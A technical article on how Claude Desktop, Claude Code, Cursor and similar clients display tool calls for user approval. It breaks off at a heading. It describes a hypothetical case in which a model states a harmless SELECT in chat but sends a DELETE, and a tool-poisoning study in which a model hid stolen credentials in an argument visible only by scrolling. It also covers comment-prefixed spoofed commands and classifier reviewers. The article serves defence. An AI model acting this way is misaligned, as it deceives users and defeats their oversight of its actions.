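# How Claude, Cursor, VS Code with Copilot, ChatGPT and Similar Clients Display Tool Calls for Approval

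## From the model's request to the approval prompt

An approval prompt is a dialog, card or terminal question that lets the user of an AI application allow or refuse an action before it runs. Chat applications such as Claude Desktop and ChatGPT show these prompts, as do the terminal coding agent Claude Code and the code editors Cursor and VS Code, the latter through GitHub Copilot. The action may be a shell command, a file edit, a database query or an email. Products differ in how much of the action they show the user.

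Every such action starts as a tool call. A language model only produces output and cannot send an email or delete a file itself, so developers give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in the JSON data format, containing the tool's name and a set of named values called arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. For most tools, the application extracts the arguments, performs the operation and returns the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps, in which the application also runs the code.

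That application is the client. Some of its tools are built in, typically a shell and a file editor. Others come from MCP servers, which are programs on the user's machine or elsewhere that offer tools through a common protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Official MCP texts call the application a "host" and use "client" for the connector inside it. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, also lists Claude Desktop and Cursor as hosts. Here, "client" has its everyday meaning of the whole application.

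*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for a client to ask before running a tool call. A model may call a destructive tool by mistake, or because an attacker planted an instruction in something the model read. The second case, called prompt injection, is more dangerous. The developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a web page containing a planted instruction and email the user's files to a stranger. Mistral AI's *Human-in-the-loop* uses email as its example of a call that needs a person's approval first. However, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in March that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which limits what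 the agent's code can reach.

### One call, step by step

A harmless example will do for every client. Suppose an MCP server named `reports` offers a tool, `send_report`, that emails a report. It takes five arguments, and the model fills them in like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_report",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "finance@example.com",
    "cc": "audit@example.com",
    "subject": "Third-quarter report",
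    "attachment": "q3-report.pdf",
    "body": "Dear colleagues, ... (3,000 characters in all)"
  }
}
```

The model can request the tool because the client earlier sent the server a `tools/list` request, received the tool's definition and passed it to the model. The client now has the model's request, but the tool has not run yet.

The client checks its permission rules before it prompts the user. Anthropic's developer documentation gives a fixed order for these checks in Claude Code. Claude Code first runs hooks, which are small programs that can inspect and block a call. It then applies rules that deny a call, "ask" rules that require a prompt, the session's permission mode, and rules that allow a call. A call reaches the function that asks the user only if an "ask" rule matches it or the other steps leave it undecided, and in one mode a classifier reviews many calls in the user's place.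 The allow rule `mcp__reports__*` matches every tool on the `reports` server. With that rule in place, `send_report` would ordinarily run without a prompt, whatever address was in `cc`.

If the call does need an answer, the client builds something to display. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* has sample code for this step, and it is instructive. The main sample prints the tool's name. For a shell command it adds the command and a description, if there is one. For any other tool it prints the entire input. Shorter samples in the same guide print only that Claude wants to use a tool, with the tool's name. A developer who copied the main sample would put all five arguments of `send_report` in front of the user; one who copied a shorter one would show none. (Anthropic's intention is that developers put their own interface in place of the shorter samples' question.)

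The client then waits for the user's answer. In Anthropic's design, execution can stay paused indefinitely. In the main sample, any answer other than "y" counts as a refusal, which goes back to the model with a message, and the model may then try something else. If the user approves, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, the server sends the email, and the result goes back to the model.

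A client's approval prompt can't cover every tool. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own machines. When the model calls only these tools, the operation has usually finished before the response reaches the client, so there is nothing left to approve. An MCP server can also respond to a `tools/call` by requesting more input from the user, which the client may display. This request looks like an approval prompt, but it isn't one because the client has already sent the call.

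### Display and execution are separate code

Nothing in this sequence guarantees that the text on screen matches the values the client later sends. The code that displays the arguments and the code that acts on them start from the same request, but developers write them separately, and either can have its own bugs.

VS Code's *Language Model Tool API*, a guide for people who write editor extensions, explicitly gives each tool one method, `prepareInvocation`, to compose the confirmation message and another, `invoke`, to do the work. In the guide's own example, a few dozen lines of code for counting open tabs, the two methods disagree slightly, though harmlessly. If the model passes the number 0 for the tab group, the message refers to tab group 0, but `invoke` counts the first group, as it does for the number 1. If the model passes no number, the message is only about counting the open tabs,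 but `invoke` counts just those in the active group.

The argument values can also change after the user has answered the prompt. Anthropic's guide documents this as a feature. According to the guide, the approval function may return modified arguments, and if it doesn't, the tool runs with the model's original input. The guide's sample rewrites the paths in an approved shell command so that it works in a sandbox directory, and the model isn't told. Although this change is protective, the machine runs a different command from the one the user approved.

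### Who writes the text in the prompt

An approval prompt for `send_report` might show a title, a tool name, a sentence of explanation, the arguments and a warning. These can look similar on screen, but they come from different parties, and a user has different reasons to believe each one.

| Text in the prompt | Where it comes from | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The model's request, repeating a name the server chose | Identifies the tool, but only within one server |
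| Arguments | The model's request | The values that the tool will run with, unless the client changes them |
| Title | The server | A display name of the server's choosing |
| Annotations, such as read-only or destructive | The server | Hints, possibly false |
| Description of the tool | The server | The server's own account |
| Description of this particular call | The model | The model's own account |
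| Warnings, the question, button labels | The client | As good as the client's checks |

A tool's name does not reliably identify the tool, because two servers can each offer one called `search`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, warns that even the servers may share a name. It recommends that clients distinguish such tools, for example by adding a prefix that identifies the server.

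Annotations affect whether a prompt appears more than what it contains. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside systems. If it marks nothing, the defaults are that the tool is not read-only, may be destructive, is not safe to repeat, and contacts outside systems. A client may skip the prompt for a read-only tool from a server it trusts. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers said that confirmation prompts were the most common use of annotations, but that no client displayed the annotations as context inside the prompt. They also acknowledged that a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

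The same maintainers think a title is safe to display because the worst outcome is a bad display name. Basil Hosmer argued during the original review that clients should ignore everything in the annotations of an untrusted server, including the title. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for the protocol's TypeScript library, also lists the title among the hints that may not describe a tool faithfully. For approval prompts, Hosmer's argument is stronger. If the `reports` server gave `send_report` the title "Preview report", a user who read only the title would approve an email while expecting a preview.

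The model's own description deserves the same caution. Claude's shell tool, Bash, takes a `description` argument next to the `command` argument. The model writes both, and Anthropic's main sample prints both. If injected text has steered the model into a harmful command, the description printed underneath comes from the same compromised source. Because the command is what will run, the arguments are the part of a prompt that most needs to be complete, but they also take up the most room.

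### Five ways to display an argument

A client can treat each argument in one of five ways, so a single approval prompt may show `to` in full, cut off `body` and leave out `cc`.

| Treatment | What the user would see of the `send_report` body | How to read the rest before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in full | All 3,000 characters | Scrolling, at most |
| Collapsed | A "details" arrow, or a few lines with a control to expand them | Click or press a key |
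| Truncated | The first 200 characters, with or without an ellipsis | The prompt offers no way |
| Summarized | "Sends the third-quarter figures to finance" | The prompt offers no way |
| Omitted | Nothing | The prompt offers no way |

Clients combine these methods. A short preview with a working "show more" control counts as collapsed, since the user can open the whole value with one click. Arguments displayed raw below a summary still count as shown in full. Truncation is worse without an ellipsis, because the user has no sign that anything is missing.

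People most often confuse truncation with scrolling. A user can scroll to read text that runs past the edge of the window, but not text that the client truncated, because the client never put it in the prompt. Someone who reports a "cut off" command may be describing either.

The arithmetic shows how quickly a terminal runs out of space. The traditional terminal window is 80 columns wide and 24 rows high. A body of 3,000 characters needs

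3,000 ÷ 80 = 37.5, so 38 rows,

which is 14 more than the window holds, before the client has printed a single recipient or answer option. And 38 is a minimum, since borders narrow the text and every paragraph break leaves a row partly empty. Give the tool name, the four short arguments and three answer options a row each, and 16 rows remain for the body. They hold 1,280 characters, about 43 percent of it. The client has to let the rest scroll, collapse it or cut it.

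Letting long input scroll can also hide arguments from the user. If a developer uses the main Python sample from Anthropic's guide unchanged, it prints the input of `send_report` as roughly 40 rows of unbroken text, followed by the question. A terminal keeps the newest rows in view, so the user sees the question and the 23 rows above it, all from the end of the body. The `to` and `cc` addresses were on the first row, which has scrolled off the top. By the definitions above, this prompt shows every argument in full, but a user who answers without scrolling up approves an email without seeing where it goes.

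The order of the arguments and the part of the text visible in the dialog therefore both affect what the user sees. A dialog that opened at the top of the same text would show the addresses and hide the end of the message, which is better for most emails.

### What the MCP specification asks of clients

The Model Context Protocol specification dated 28 July 2026 covers confirmation in a few lines. It states that there should always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call, and that applications should present confirmation prompts. It also recommends that clients "show tool inputs to the user before calling the server" to prevent malicious or accidental data exfiltration. For example, this would let the user spot an unexpected address in the `cc` field of `send_report`.

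All of these are SHOULDs. A capitalized SHOULD is a strong recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, while a MUST is binding. The one MUST that bears directly on approval requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol overview states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this lowercase "must" lacks the special force that the overview gives such words only when they are capitalized. The overview also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles.

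The texts also differ slightly on which calls require an approval prompt. The overview refers to "any tool", one passage on tools refers to "operations", and the list of security recommendations refers to "sensitive operations" without defining "sensitive". Yao and colleagues found that many clients don't ask for approval by default.

The recommendation to show inputs doesn't say how much of them a client should show. A client that prints the first 200 characters of an email's body and hides the `cc` field until the user clicks an arrow may or may not meet the recommendation, depending on how it is read. The protocol leaves the form of the interface to each implementer, and the vendors have made quite different choices.

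## Claude Desktop and Claude Code

Anthropic makes both Claude Desktop and Claude Code. Claude Desktop's tool calls go to connectors, the MCP servers that link Claude to outside services, while Claude Code mostly runs shell commands and edits files. Claude Desktop also has a Code tab that runs Claude Code, so it can show approval prompts for both kinds of tool call.

### Claude Desktop

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), a study from the New York Institute of Technology in Vancouver, tested seven clients against tool poisoning, in which a malicious server hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. It reports that Claude Desktop's approval dialog contains every argument of a call, but the user must scroll horizontally to read complete values.

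For `send_report`, this would matter little for the addresses and a lot for the body. An address like `finance@example.com` fits on almost any line. If the dialog had room for 100 characters of each value, the user would see

100 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 3 percent

of the body before scrolling. Reading the rest would mean pulling one line of text sideways through another 29 widths of the dialog. By the definitions above this still counts as shown in full, but it is much harder to read than the same text wrapped over 38 rows.

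The researchers built their attack around this weakness. The model put stolen credentials into a "sidenote" argument, which users could see only by scrolling the dialog. The attack therefore depends on people approving calls without reading them carefully. The researchers assume this in their threat model, and it seems plausible for someone who answers dozens of prompts a day. They submitted their revision on 27 April 2026, so the finding describes Claude Desktop no later than that date, and the layout may have changed since.

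Less is documented about the choices the prompt offers. Anthropic's dated changelog for Claude Code (2026) covers the rest of Claude Desktop only in passing and doesn't list the buttons on the connector prompt. It does describe a related prompt in Slack. Since 14 October 2026, when a connector action needs approval, Claude in Slack has posted a private card with two choices, "Allow once" and "Deny". Other people in the thread see only that Claude is waiting. Claude Desktop may well offer different choices, so the Slack card doesn't show whether an approval in Claude Desktop covers later calls.

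### A year of changes to Claude Code's prompts

Claude Code is much better documented than Claude Desktop. The table lists the main changes to Claude Code's display in 2026, by release date. The web version of the changelog collapses long lists of bug fixes, so the table leaves out smaller ones.

| Date (2026) | What changed for the user |
|---|---|
| 7 January | In the VS Code extension, the button for a lasting approval names what it covers, as in "Yes, allow npm for this project" |
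| 26 February | "Always allow" suggestions for compound shell commands use a separate prefix for each part |
| 13 March | When a hook requires confirmation, the prompt names the hook's source |
| 17 April | Multi-line commands that open with a comment appear in full in the transcript |
| 28 April | Dialogs taller than the terminal can scroll |
| 13 May | File-edit prompts regain the option to view the diff in a connected editor |
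| 22 June | Prompts from background subagents appear in the main session and identify the agent |
| 18 August | Prompt text and "don't ask again" options match what an approval covers |
| 1 September | Shell prompts lose the explanation that Ctrl+E used to open |
| 30 September | A count such as "2 of 5" appears when several prompts are waiting |
| 1 October | The oldest waiting prompt appears first |
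| 22 October | `sed -i` gets an ordinary shell prompt in place of a simulated edit |
| 30 October | The "Recently blocked" list refuses approval of a call the user can't read in full |

Most of these changes give users more information when deciding whether to approve a tool call. The September removal gives them less, and the change to `sed -i` has both a benefit and a drawback.

### Shell commands

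A shell command can come with a description written by the model. The description helps users who can't read shell syntax, but it is not an independent check on the command. The changelog refers to a "standard Bash prompt" but doesn't specify whether the description appears in it, or where.

Until 1 September 2026, users could also press Ctrl+E for an explanation of the command. In January, Anthropic had changed its "permission explainer" to stop classing routine work such as `npm install` as medium risk, which suggests that the explanation included a risk rating. The changelog doesn't include a reason for the removal. Experienced developers probably lost little, but novices now have to rely on the command itself and any description shown with it.

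The April fix for comments dealt with a simple trick. Consider this command:

```bash
# List the old reports
rm -r old-reports
```

A command can begin with a line that the shell ignores and then delete a folder. Before 17 April, a user might not have seen all of such a command in the transcript, the running record of the session. Anthropic called this a "UI-spoofing vector", meaning a way to make the interface display something misleading. The changelog entry covers only the transcript, so it doesn't show whether the approval prompt ever had the same fault.

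Claude Code used to display `sed -i`, a standard command that edits a file in place, as a simulated file edit. Since 22 October it has shown the command in the ordinary shell prompt and run it as written. For `sed -i 's/draft/final/' q3-report.txt`, a preview can show which lines will change, but with the new prompt the user has to work that out from the command. The new prompt is harder to read but more trustworthy, because it shows the command that will run rather than a prediction of its effect. Claude Code's `/rewind` command also no longer restores files that `sed -i` has changed.

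In its ordinary mode, Claude Code runs some shell commands without a prompt because it classes them as read-only. Anthropic added several to this group in March 2026, including `lsof`, `pgrep` and `printf`. It has also removed or narrowed some exemptions. `pyright`, a code checker, has needed approval since 5 October, and `which` has needed it with certain flags since 6 November.

### What "don't ask again" covers

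When a user gives a shell command lasting approval, Claude Code usually saves a prefix rule. Later commands that begin with the same words run without an approval prompt.

Compound commands make this harder. Anthropic's example is `cd /tmp && git fetch && git push`, which changes folder, downloads changes and then uploads some. Before 26 February, Claude Code treated the whole line as one command when it suggested a rule, so the rule was not very useful because the exact line might never come up again. Claude Code now works out a prefix for each part. The resulting rules avoid more prompts, but they also allow more commands. If one of them covers `git push`, a later push can run without a prompt even if it has nothing to do with `/tmp` or fetching.

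The label needs to show the user how far this permission extends. According to the 18 August entry, display text and "don't ask again" options "now always match what a grant would cover", which implies that they sometimes didn't before. As of the same release, Claude Code doesn't offer "don't ask again" when it can't fully display a call's contents. The entry mentions no restriction on approving such a call once.

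Lasting approvals can also remain in effect after the task that prompted them. Since 15 July, Claude Code has saved "always allow" rules at the root of the repository, so an approval given in one worktree (a separate working copy of the same repository) also applies in later sessions and in the other worktrees.

### File edits

A file edit is easiest to judge as a diff, which lists the lines the edit removes and adds. When a code editor is connected to the terminal, Claude Code's file-edit prompt offers to open the diff in the editor. This helps considerably with long edits, because an editor has more room than a terminal dialog and shows the surrounding code. The option had disappeared before Anthropic restored it on 13 May.

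The editor also lets the user change the proposed text before accepting it. Since 15 April, Claude Code's Write tool has notified the model when the user does this. That is better than the sandbox sample in Anthropic's developer guide, which rewrites an approved command without notifying the model. The notification makes the model less likely to base its next step on text that was never saved.

Users can approve edits for a whole session. One option lets Claude edit files in the project's `.claude` folder, which holds settings and instructions for Claude Code, or in the equivalent folder in the user's home directory. On 8 September Anthropic reworded this option to state that it allows those edits for the rest of the session. Session-wide approval has exceptions. Since 2 June, the mode that accepts edits automatically has prompted the user before Claude writes certain configuration files,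 such as `.npmrc`, that can cause other programs to run code.

### MCP calls

The changelog has much less on how Claude Code displays an MCP call such as `send_report`. No entry specifies which of the five arguments appear, in what order, or whether the prompt names the server. The New York Institute of Technology researchers found that Claude Code shows tool descriptions on its configuration pages during server setup but obscures important information when the tools run. A user might therefore have read the server's description of `send_report` weeks before the tool sends its first email.

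The tool in the example has no `description` argument, so the prompt would not include a model-written sentence like the one that accompanies shell commands. However, the model does write the subject and body arguments, which will be sent in the email, and injected instructions could influence either.

Before 14 October, an approval rule for one MCP server could also apply to any server whose name began with the first server's name followed by the separator `__`. For example, a rule for `mcp__reports` also allowed a server called `reports__archive`, so a user could have approved the second server without knowing it. Anthropic has since limited each rule to the server it names.

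In June Anthropic introduced rules that also match a tool's arguments, which could in principle limit an approval of `send_report` to calls that send to `finance@example.com`. The only example in the changelog blocks subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts, from using a particular model. That example doesn't show that the approval prompt ever offers such a rule for an MCP tool.

After a call runs, Claude Code may show less of it than the approval prompt did. Since 20 March, it has collapsed MCP calls that read or search into one line, "Queried" followed by the server's name, which the user can expand with Ctrl+O. Since April, it has shown messages sent through a Slack MCP server with a compact header containing the channel's name. These summaries are reasonable for a record of finished work, but a user who wants to check what an MCP call contained may have to expand it.

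### Long prompts and waiting prompts

The body of `send_report` is too long for a traditional terminal window. Since 28 April, users have been able to scroll any dialog that overflows the terminal, using the arrow keys, Page Up and Page Down, Home and End, or the mouse wheel. Scrolling works in both the normal view and fullscreen mode.

The August rule for contents that "cannot" be fully displayed came almost four months later, so some prompts were evidently still incomplete even with scrolling. The changelog doesn't specify when this happens or give a length limit.

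A user can also give the wrong answer or answer the wrong prompt. Until 18 August, pressing an arrow key and Enter in quick succession could select the option highlighted before the arrow key took effect, so a user who moved from "yes" to "no" might have approved the call. Until 1 October, a new prompt could cover the one the user was reading, so an answer meant for the first might have gone to the second. Claude Code now keeps the oldest prompt in front, but prompts with a countdown still open on top.

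Claude Code used to automatically refuse a background subagent's calls if they needed approval. Since 22 June, it has shown the approval prompts in the main session and indicated which agent made the call. Pressing Escape refuses only that call.

### The VS Code extension, the Code tab and cloud sessions

Anthropic's Claude Code extension for VS Code, which is separate from GitHub Copilot, gives the user more control over where an approval applies. Since 9 January, its prompt has had a selector for where to save a rule: this project, all projects, settings shared with the team, or the current session only. Since September, users have been able to change the selection with the left and right arrow keys. The same click can therefore have very different consequences depending on this small control. Since February, the extension has remembered the last choice between sessions, so someone who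 once chose "all projects" should check the selector before approving again.

Since 17 September, the extension has also let the user accept or reject each change in a proposed diff separately. A fold button, added on 4 September, moves the prompt out of the way so that the user can reread the conversation behind it and check whether the call matches what they asked for.

The changelog covers the behaviour of Claude Desktop's Code tab more than its layout. For example, Claude Code skips nearly all approval prompts in bypass mode, but a dangerous deletion used to trigger one. Since 22 October, the Code tab and the VS Code extension have instead refused the command at once and suggested that Claude rewrite it, so that an unattended session can continue.

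In cloud sessions, Claude Code runs on a remote machine and sends approval prompts to the user's browser, phone or desktop application, where the user answers them. Since 17 September, an unanswered prompt has stayed on screen when the remote container restarts. A faulty release later caused cloud sessions to lose some answers, a bug Anthropic fixed on 6 October. Since 6 November, a session that moves to another machine may discard its temporary approvals if it can't carry over all the rules that restrict them. The user may then have to answer the same question twice, but discarding the approvals prevents the session from keeping permissions without their limits.

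When an MCP server sent a request for the user to fill in a form, cloud sessions also used to cancel it without displaying it. They began showing a card for forms on 31 October and a similar card for links on 3 November.

### Auto mode

The approval display matters only when a prompt appears, and many Claude Code users now see fewer prompts. In auto mode, a classifier model decides on many tool calls in the user's place by judging whether each proposed action is safe enough to run.

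Anthropic made auto mode a default in stages:

| Date (2026) | Sessions that start in auto mode if the user has configured no permission mode |
|---|---|
| 25 September | Interactive sessions that use a third-party provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, or have telemetry off |
| 28 September | All interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, on every plan and provider |
| 29 September | Also non-interactive `claude -p` runs and Python Agent SDK sessions, if they use a third-party provider or have telemetry off |
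| 16 October | No longer `claude -p` and Agent SDK sessions that use a third-party provider, have telemetry off or run on a fresh install |

A user can still override the default by choosing another mode. The 28 September entry mentions the terminal and VS Code but not the Code tab or cloud sessions, so it's unclear from the entry which mode those start in.

Anthropic encouraged users to adopt auto mode for months before making it the default. In May it dropped the requirement to consent before using the mode. On 26 August it added a tip to shell prompts that let users answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" with one keystroke. That answer has an unusually broad scope because it approves the command on screen and also hands future decisions to the reviewer.

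In auto mode, `send_report` may run without the user ever seeing the `cc` address. For users who approve everything, this is little worse than a prompt, and the classifier may catch a call they would have approved. But users who do check addresses lose the chance to do so unless they write an "ask" rule for the tool.

Claude Code still shows some prompts in auto mode. An "ask" rule triggers one, and since 13 May the dialog has listed the rule as the reason. Claude Code also prompts before it first reads a file outside the working folders. A dangerous deletion triggers a prompt too, and Claude Code refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. Since 6 November, when telemetry is off, Claude Code has prompted for or refused calls that Anthropic's server can't check.

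In October Anthropic introduced mods, plugins that can change how Claude Code itself behaves. Since 9 November Claude Code has not prompted for a mod's own tool calls, even when the user has an "ask" rule for them, although "deny" rules still apply.

When the reviewer blocks a call, Claude Code notifies the user and adds the call to a list in its `/permissions` screen, where the user can overrule the reviewer. The list has included the reason for the block since June. Since 30 October, the user has been able to approve a listed call only if they can read it in full, so they can't approve one that the terminal is too short to show. If the list shows all 3,000 characters of the `send_report` body, the user would have to enlarge a 24-row window before approving the email.

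The October rule, which prevents users from approving a blocked call when they can't view all of it, is the strictest display rule in the changelog. The strictness is sensible because the call has already failed one safety check and the user is about to reverse that decision. When an ordinary prompt's contents are incomplete, the milder documented consequence is that the user loses the "don't ask again" option. Neither rule ensures that the user reads the text.

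### Applications built on the Agent SDK

Developers can use Anthropic's Agent SDK to build Claude Code's capabilities into their own products. The SDK has no fixed approval prompt. When a call needs the user's decision, the SDK passes the tool's name and input to `canUseTool`, a function the developer writes. Anthropic's guide suggests showing this information to the user but lets the developer choose how, from a yes-or-no question in a terminal to an interface where the user can edit the request.

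Two applications built on the same SDK can therefore display `send_report` very differently, as the guide's samples do. The August improvements to Claude Code's own dialogs don't apply to prompts that other developers design.

The same applies to approval scope. The SDK can suggest a permission rule, and the developer's function can return it so that matching calls skip the prompt in future. Since 4 May, the suggestions for shell commands have included a rule that Claude Code saves in the project's local settings file. A well-designed application would offer this as a separate, clearly labelled choice, because a user who clicks a button marked "OK" could otherwise approve later calls without knowing it.

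Claude Code doesn't send the developer's function any calls that a rule or the permission mode has already settled, and in `dontAsk` mode it doesn't call the function at all. Developers have to use a hook to inspect calls that a rule has allowed.

### `send_report` in the three settings

"Not stated" means that neither the changelog nor the developer guide describes the point for a call like `send_report`, and that the researchers' account of the prompts leaves it unclear. The last column covers applications that use the `canUseTool` function.

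| | Claude Desktop | Claude Code in a terminal | Application built on the Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server name | Not stated | Part of the permission rule; whether the prompt shows it is not stated | Developer's choice |
| Tool name | Not stated | Part of the permission rule; whether the prompt shows it is not stated | Passed to the developer's code, which may omit it |
| Arguments | All five present, as of spring 2026 | Not stated | All five passed to the developer's code, which may omit any of them |
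| Long values, such as the body | Horizontal scrolling | Dialog scrolls; no "don't ask again" if the contents can't be fully displayed; length limit not stated | Developer's choice |
| Model-written text | The argument values; any added summary is not stated | The argument values; any added summary is not stated | The argument values; the developer may add a summary |
| Editing before approval | Not stated | Not stated for MCP calls; possible for file edits in a connected editor | Possible if the developer builds it |
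| Approval scope | Not stated | One call, or a saved rule for a tool or server; which rule the prompt offers is not stated | One call, or a suggested rule that the developer's code sends back |

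## Cursor

Cursor's agent runs shell commands, fetches web pages and calls MCP tools. Its approval prompt for MCP tools is supposed to show the tool's name and hide the arguments behind an arrow. In July 2026 the arrow disappeared, and for several weeks users had to approve or reject database queries they couldn't read.

### The documented prompts

As of November 2026, Cursor's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* guide states that the client by default asks for approval before using MCP tools, and that the user can click an arrow next to the tool's name to see the arguments. An older edition of the guide, *What is MCP?*, has the same instruction.

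Cursor collapses the arguments until the user clicks an arrow, so a `send_report` call that emails the finance department initially looks the same as one that emails a stranger. Someone who never clicks the arrow is only checking which tool the model picked. After the call has run, the chat shows the arguments and the server's response in expandable views.

Cursor's documentation covers the approval choices for terminal commands better than how the prompt is laid out. Cursor runs many commands in a sandbox, and when a command has to run outside it, Cursor indicates this and asks for approval. The documentation page *Terminal*, which predates version 3.5, lists three answers for a command that failed in the sandbox: "Skip", "Run" and "Add to allowlist". The page doesn't specify how much of a long command appears at once.

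Since version 3.23 (1 October 2026), Cursor has let users require approval before the agent reads files outside the project. The approval card shows the full path and the reason for the request.

### Run modes

Whether a prompt appears depends mainly on the run mode. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes three, which apply to MCP calls as follows:

| Run mode | MCP calls that run without a prompt | When the user gets a prompt |
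|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Allowlisted tools, and any call the classifier allows | The classifier blocks a call and the agent still wants to make it |
| Allowlist | Allowlisted tools | The agent calls any other tool |
| Run Everything | All | Normally never |

Separate protections can still require approval for browser tools, file deletion and changes to files outside the project. Cloud Agents, which run on their own remote machines, never ask for approval.

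Auto-review has been the recommended default since version 3.6 (29 May 2026). According to the MCP guide, Cursor asks before using MCP tools by default, but in Auto-review a classifier reviews the call first, and the user may never see it. Cursor deprecated "Ask Every Time" a week before that release, in version 3.5, so new users who want that behaviour have to choose Allowlist and leave the list empty.

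### What Auto-review reports to the user

Auto-review's classifier runs on Cursor's servers and uses small models, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Claude Haiku as the fallback. It receives the call along with the user's current request and any custom instructions. It can also read files on the user's machine, such as a script that a command would run.

When the classifier blocks a call, its explanation goes to the agent first. The agent can narrow the action, choose another tool or give up. Cursor shows the user an approval prompt only if the agent decides that the blocked action still makes sense.

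In a 2026 blog post, Cursor reported that the Auto-review classifier blocks about 4 percent of reviewed actions. The rest go ahead without a prompt. About 7 percent of chats in Auto-review mode had at least one interruption. These figures show how often Auto-review interrupts people, but they don't measure the classifier's accuracy.

Cursor's launch announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, warns that the classifier makes mistakes in both directions and is "not a security boundary". A user could add an instruction that every email needs approval, but this would only make the classifier more likely to block emails. An "ask" rule in Claude Code is stricter. The closest equivalent in Cursor is Allowlist mode with `send_report` left off the list. The announcement also recommends Allowlist mode to users who want strict control.

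### What one approval covers

Cursor's prompt offers fewer approval scopes than Claude Code's VS Code extension. *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a user's feature request, describes two choices. "Run" approved one call, and "Allowlist MCP Tool" approved the tool permanently in every chat. By July 2026 the buttons were "Skip", "Always Run" and "Run".

A staff member confirmed in *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls* that Cursor's prompt couldn't limit a lasting approval to one project or session. The settings allowlist can cover a single tool or every tool on a server. Neither kind of entry depends on the arguments, so a user who allowlists `send_report` after checking one email to `finance@example.com` also approves later emails to anyone.

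### Prompts without a tool name

The earliest of these faults concerned the tool's name and was mostly a nuisance. In version 1.6.27, built on 17 September 2025, a generic card labelled "Call MCP Tool" appeared before the real one. *Tool calls flash 'Call MCP Tool' before becoming the actual tool instance* reports that the generic card lasted a few hundred milliseconds and that its buttons didn't seem to do anything.

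A month later, a user of version 1.7.52 reported in *"MCP Tool" instead of the actual tool name* that the real name usually replaced the placeholder after a wait, but not always. This happened with several servers and models. Staff thought the cause was a race condition, meaning that the prompt could appear before the tool's name had loaded.

*MCP Tool permission misses tool name* concerns version 2.0.18, built on 27 October 2025. The user who reported it had a few dozen tools configured and couldn't tell which one the prompt was about. Staff gave the same explanation and advised waiting a moment before approving. The advice was sensible but didn't help when the name never loaded.

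In early 2026, some of Cursor's approval prompts did not name the tool. *Missing Tool Name in Agent Approval Dialog* reports that version 2.4.22, built on 26 January, showed a blank space between the heading "Executing browser tasks" and the "Skip" and "Run" buttons. Staff confirmed that the dialog was failing to show the tool's name and parameters. They suggested using the chat to work out which tool was about to run, which meant relying on what the model had written about its plans.

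Version 2.4 had a second fault: the approve and deny buttons didn't appear. In *MCP Tool Stuck on "Waiting for Approval..." with no Approve option*, staff suggested letting MCP calls run automatically in the sandbox as a workaround. This got people working again, but they could no longer approve or deny each call. A sandbox on the user's machine also can't stop a remote server from sending an email.

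### The missing arguments of July 2026

In the next regression the tool's name stayed and the arguments disappeared. (Cursor had left arguments out of a dialog before, when users installed MCP servers from links, a flaw recorded as CVE-2025-54133 in *Cursor's MCP Install Deeplink Does Not Show Arguments in its User-Dialog* (2025).)

The clearest report is *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review*, from a user of version 3.11.19. The user had connected Cursor to Supabase, a database service, and asked the agent to run some SQL. The prompt read "running execute_sql in supabase". In earlier versions the user could click on the prompt to see the query, but in this one the details opened only after the query had run.

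The name `execute_sql` tells the user almost nothing about what a call will do. Take these two queries, for example:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
DELETE FROM orders;
```

The first counts the orders and the second deletes all of them. With version 3.11.19, both would have produced the same prompt.

A staff member called the fault "a known regression, not intended". A recent change to how Cursor drew tool calls had stopped the arguments from appearing on the approval prompt, and the interface offered no other way to review them beforehand. Staff collected the reports in one thread, *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, which makes it possible to follow the fault through successive versions:

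| Version | Build date (2026) | What users reported |
|---|---|---|
| 3.10.20 | 7 July | No arguments and no control to open them |
| 3.11.19 | 12 July | SQL readable only after the query has run |
| 3.12.17 | 17 July | Only the tool's name and the buttons, on Windows and macOS |
| 3.13.25 | 28 July | Still present |
| 3.14.7 | 30 July | Still present, on macOS and Ubuntu |
| 3.15.6 | 6 August | Still present |
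| 3.15.12 Nightly | 7 August | Fixed, according to one user |

The first person to mention 3.10.20 thought the change might have come earlier, so the starting version is uncertain.

The fault also affected prompts that followed an Auto-review block. One user wanted to read a document before the agent created it with a tool called `create-doc`, but the prompt showed only a summary, roughly that the call would create a document and had a side effect. The classifier had already blocked the call, and the user had to override the block or accept it without seeing the document's text.

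### The advice staff gave

While the fault lasted, staff recommended three precautions:

- Keep risky tools off "Always Run", so that each call stops at a prompt with a "Skip" button.
- Ask the agent to state the exact SQL or arguments in the chat before it calls the tool.
- Restrict the server to read-only access where it supports this.

The first precaution lets the user refuse a call but gives them no more information about it. The second helps catch accidental mistakes, since a user may notice a wrong table name in the chat. However, nothing ensures that the query in the chat matches the one in the tool call. A model following planted instructions could write a harmless `SELECT` in the chat and send a `DELETE` to the server.

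Only the third precaution works without the model's cooperation, provided the server enforces the restriction. It also rules out the work many people connected the server to do. *Reading content of mcp tool calls* describes the fault as "mildly annoying" with Supabase already set to read-only, but calls it unimaginable to allow writes that can't be reviewed.

### Why the "Detailed" setting didn't help

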